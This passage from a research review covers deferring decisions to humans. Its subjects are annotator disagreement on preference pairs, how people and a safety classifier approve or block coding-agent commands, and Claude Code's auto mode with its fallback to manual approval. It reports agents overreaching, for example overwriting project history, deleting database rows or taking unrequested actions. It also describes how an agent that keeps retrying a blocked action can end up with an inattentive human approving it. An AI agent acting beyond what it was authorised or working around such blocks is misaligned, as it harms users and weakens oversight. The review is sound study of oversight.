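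Terven and colleagues also tested the selector on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, using the scaling they had fitted on TriviaQA. When the required accuracy was 65%, a right answer earned 0.35 points and a wrong one lost 0.65, so answering raised the score only if more than 65% of the answers were right. The selector again scored higher than the original model, but its average score across the two required accuracy levels was below zero, so the system would have done better to abstain on every question.

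## Evidence on the people who receive deferred decisions

Some of the experiments described so far assume that the person who receives a deferred decision gets it right. Studies of people who compare chatbot answers or approve agents' actions give a better idea of how well people make these decisions, but none of the studies used a reward margin to choose which cases people saw.

### How often people agree about two answers

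In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with those of their crowdworkers on about 320 pairs of responses, and the two groups agreed about 63% of the time. They suspected that the sample was harder than usual, because their reward model also did several points worse on it. But the sample came from data that excluded the weakest preferences, so agreement on the closest pairs was probably even lower. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, so passing its comparisons to a crowdworker would not have brought the choices closer to the researchers' own.

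If opinion were split in the same proportion on every pair, 63% agreement would mean that about 75% of people preferred the more popular response (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63). In the earlier example of divided opinion, deferring to one other person did the most harm at that split.

MultiPref, a newer dataset, has two crowdworker labels and two expert labels for each of 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. About 26% of the labels are ties. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate label. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Those are the easier pairs, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. The outcome can therefore depend on whether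 a system defers to an expert or a crowdworker.

Four labels are too few to tell how divided opinion is on a single pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) released a dataset from five countries in which at least ten people labelled the responses to each of more than 2,500 prompts. Even with ten votes, the estimated share of people who prefer one response has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points when opinion is evenly split.

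A scorer's margin doesn't always identify the pairs of answers on which people disagree most. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments that an LLM judge had already scored. Two people agreed on 58.4% of pairs with a small gap between the judge's scores, 51.5% with a medium gap and 58.3% with a large one. A system that deferred on small gaps would therefore have missed the pairs on which people disagreed most.

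### Slight preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently people judge the same responses. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
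| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. With so few comparisons, the difference between the rows could be due to chance, but it fits the pattern in Llama 2, where reward models were least accurate on the pairs that people found closest.

The earlier case for asking the user treated the user's choice as right by definition, so it is weaker if the user might choose differently three days later. Asking still looks worthwhile for strong preferences. Users repeated 73.9% of their strong choices, while existing Skywork reward models predicted 58.8% of them on average. However, the researchers also trained a reward model on other participants' choices, and it predicted 72.8%, so there is much less to gain from interrupting the user when such a model is available.

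Published agreement figures can look much better than this because researchers often remove the hardest cases first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five people compare each pair and didn't let them call a tie. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

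| Data | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All preferences | 0.489 |
| Three most similar preferences per pair, without the 10% of pairs where even these differed widely | 0.843 |
| Same, without the 22% of pairs that averaged to a tie | 0.878 |

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for a larger dataset after similar filtering of outliers. A reviewer of near ties is unlikely to be that consistent, because a deferred case usually goes to one person and nobody removes the outliers.

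People comparing two responses directly can find differences that separate ratings don't show. In HelpSteer2, annotators first rated each response separately for helpfulness, then compared the two. When both responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of pairs. Equal ratings are therefore weak evidence that a direct comparison would be pointless.

### Why people disagree

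Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied pairs of responses where annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
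|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one disputed pair, a user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Only the user can say which length is more useful, because another annotator would be reporting a personal preference. At most a quarter of the disagreements involved errors, so asking the user would probably settle more disagreements than asking an expert.

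A threshold on the margin would miss many of these pairs. On HelpSteer2, a reward model that predicted helpfulness ratings gave an average margin of 1.57 when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they disagreed. Pairs that most annotators called ties also got wide margins. On MultiPref, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave its preferred response an average probability of 76% on those ties, compared with 84% when annotators agreed on a winner. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score, which raised the AUROC for separating disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16.

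### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Annotators are paid to study each pair, but someone approving an agent's actions is usually trying to get other work done. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user to approve commands before it runs them. In its auto mode, a classifier built on a language model allows or blocks actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial that compared user approval with auto mode.

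A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
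|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command the classifier allowed, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If they had made the final decision on every command it blocked, the share would have fallen to 13.0%. The 13.0% figure is probably too low, because people should pay more attention to a prompt that follows a block than to a routine one. But it shows how much a system can lose by deferring a correct decision to an inattentive person.

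Because the command was planted, the right answer is known, and people and the classifier face the same test. The large sample also makes the 13.6% precise to within about 2 percentage points. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated could instead have made them more careful.

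The trial also did not measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

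In most of those misses, the classifier misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change and the agent overwrote the project's history, the classifier might treat the request as permission. An attentive user could easily settle such a case.

Almost any developer who read a dangerous command carefully would block it, so the trial mainly measures attention. Near ties also require judgement, and a person who reads both options carefully may still do no better than chance at picking the right one.

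### People who approve what a model escalates

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested what happens when a model correctly passes doubtful actions to a person. People with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks. One group of 34 people decided on every action. Another group of 44 decided only on the ten actions that a language model escalated, including all seven unrequested ones.

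| | Asked about every action | Asked about escalated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Average time per prompt | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Necessary actions carried out | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Unrequested actions approved | 40.3% | 46.1% |

The model escalated every action it should have, but people approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. Fewer prompts gave people more time to consider each one, but they didn't block more actions. The groups were too small to conclude that escalation made people less careful.

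Some approvals were reasonable. More than 80% of people in each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which is harmless and possibly useful. A $12 travel insurance policy might also be welcome. These choices are more like near ties than the planted commands were, and Yan judged them by what the user had requested rather than what the user might want. But about 36% of people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

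A further 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The protection an "ask" rule gives therefore depends on how well people decide when asked. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is weaker.

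### Attention over many prompts

In Anthropic's trial, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start. A trial could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same number of prompts and randomizing where the dangerous command appears. Testers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue accounts for only part of the problem.

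*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 to 2013 which found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. It adds that people may be unable to judge an agent's action from the prompt alone, because the relevant information is elsewhere in the task.

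*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. More informative prompts might therefore help as much as fewer prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be undone.

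A deferral rule can also account for the recipient's workload. The earlier formulas gave the recipient a fixed error rate, but *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy fall as people handle more cases. A less accurate recipient lowers the best margin threshold, so a system that has already deferred many cases should defer near ties less often.

### Approvals and harm in ordinary use

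Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The rejection rate for plans suggests that the same users exercise judgement when asked about the direction of the work. But plans also contain more to object to, and a user may reject one just to change a detail.

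A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either started a session this way or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another form of supervision, in which experienced users let the agent work for longer but interrupt it more often during complex tasks.

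Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

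Unlike the trial, this comparison covers people's own projects and actual harm. But users chose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 400 auto-mode ones. At the same percentages, about 6 manual sessions and 10 auto-mode sessions would be harmful. To establish that auto mode reduces harm, Anthropic would need to assign users to a mode at random and count harm across all their sessions.

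### Returning to manual approval

Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 14, 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in a later version. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. The agent can also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running without an interface for asking anyone.

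This rule defers after repeated blocks rather than after a single low-confidence decision. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, independently each time, 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions, and three in a row would be extremely rare. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because an agent that retries a legitimate task may hit the same misunderstanding. The user can resolve these cases by explaining what they meant.

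The rule is riskier when the classifier is right to block, because an agent that persists with a harmful approach eventually gets a human decision, and most testers approved the dangerous command they saw. People may be much more careful after a series of blocks, but the trial only tested a dangerous command that appeared among routine prompts. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or enter the command themselves, which takes more deliberate effort than clicking "approve".
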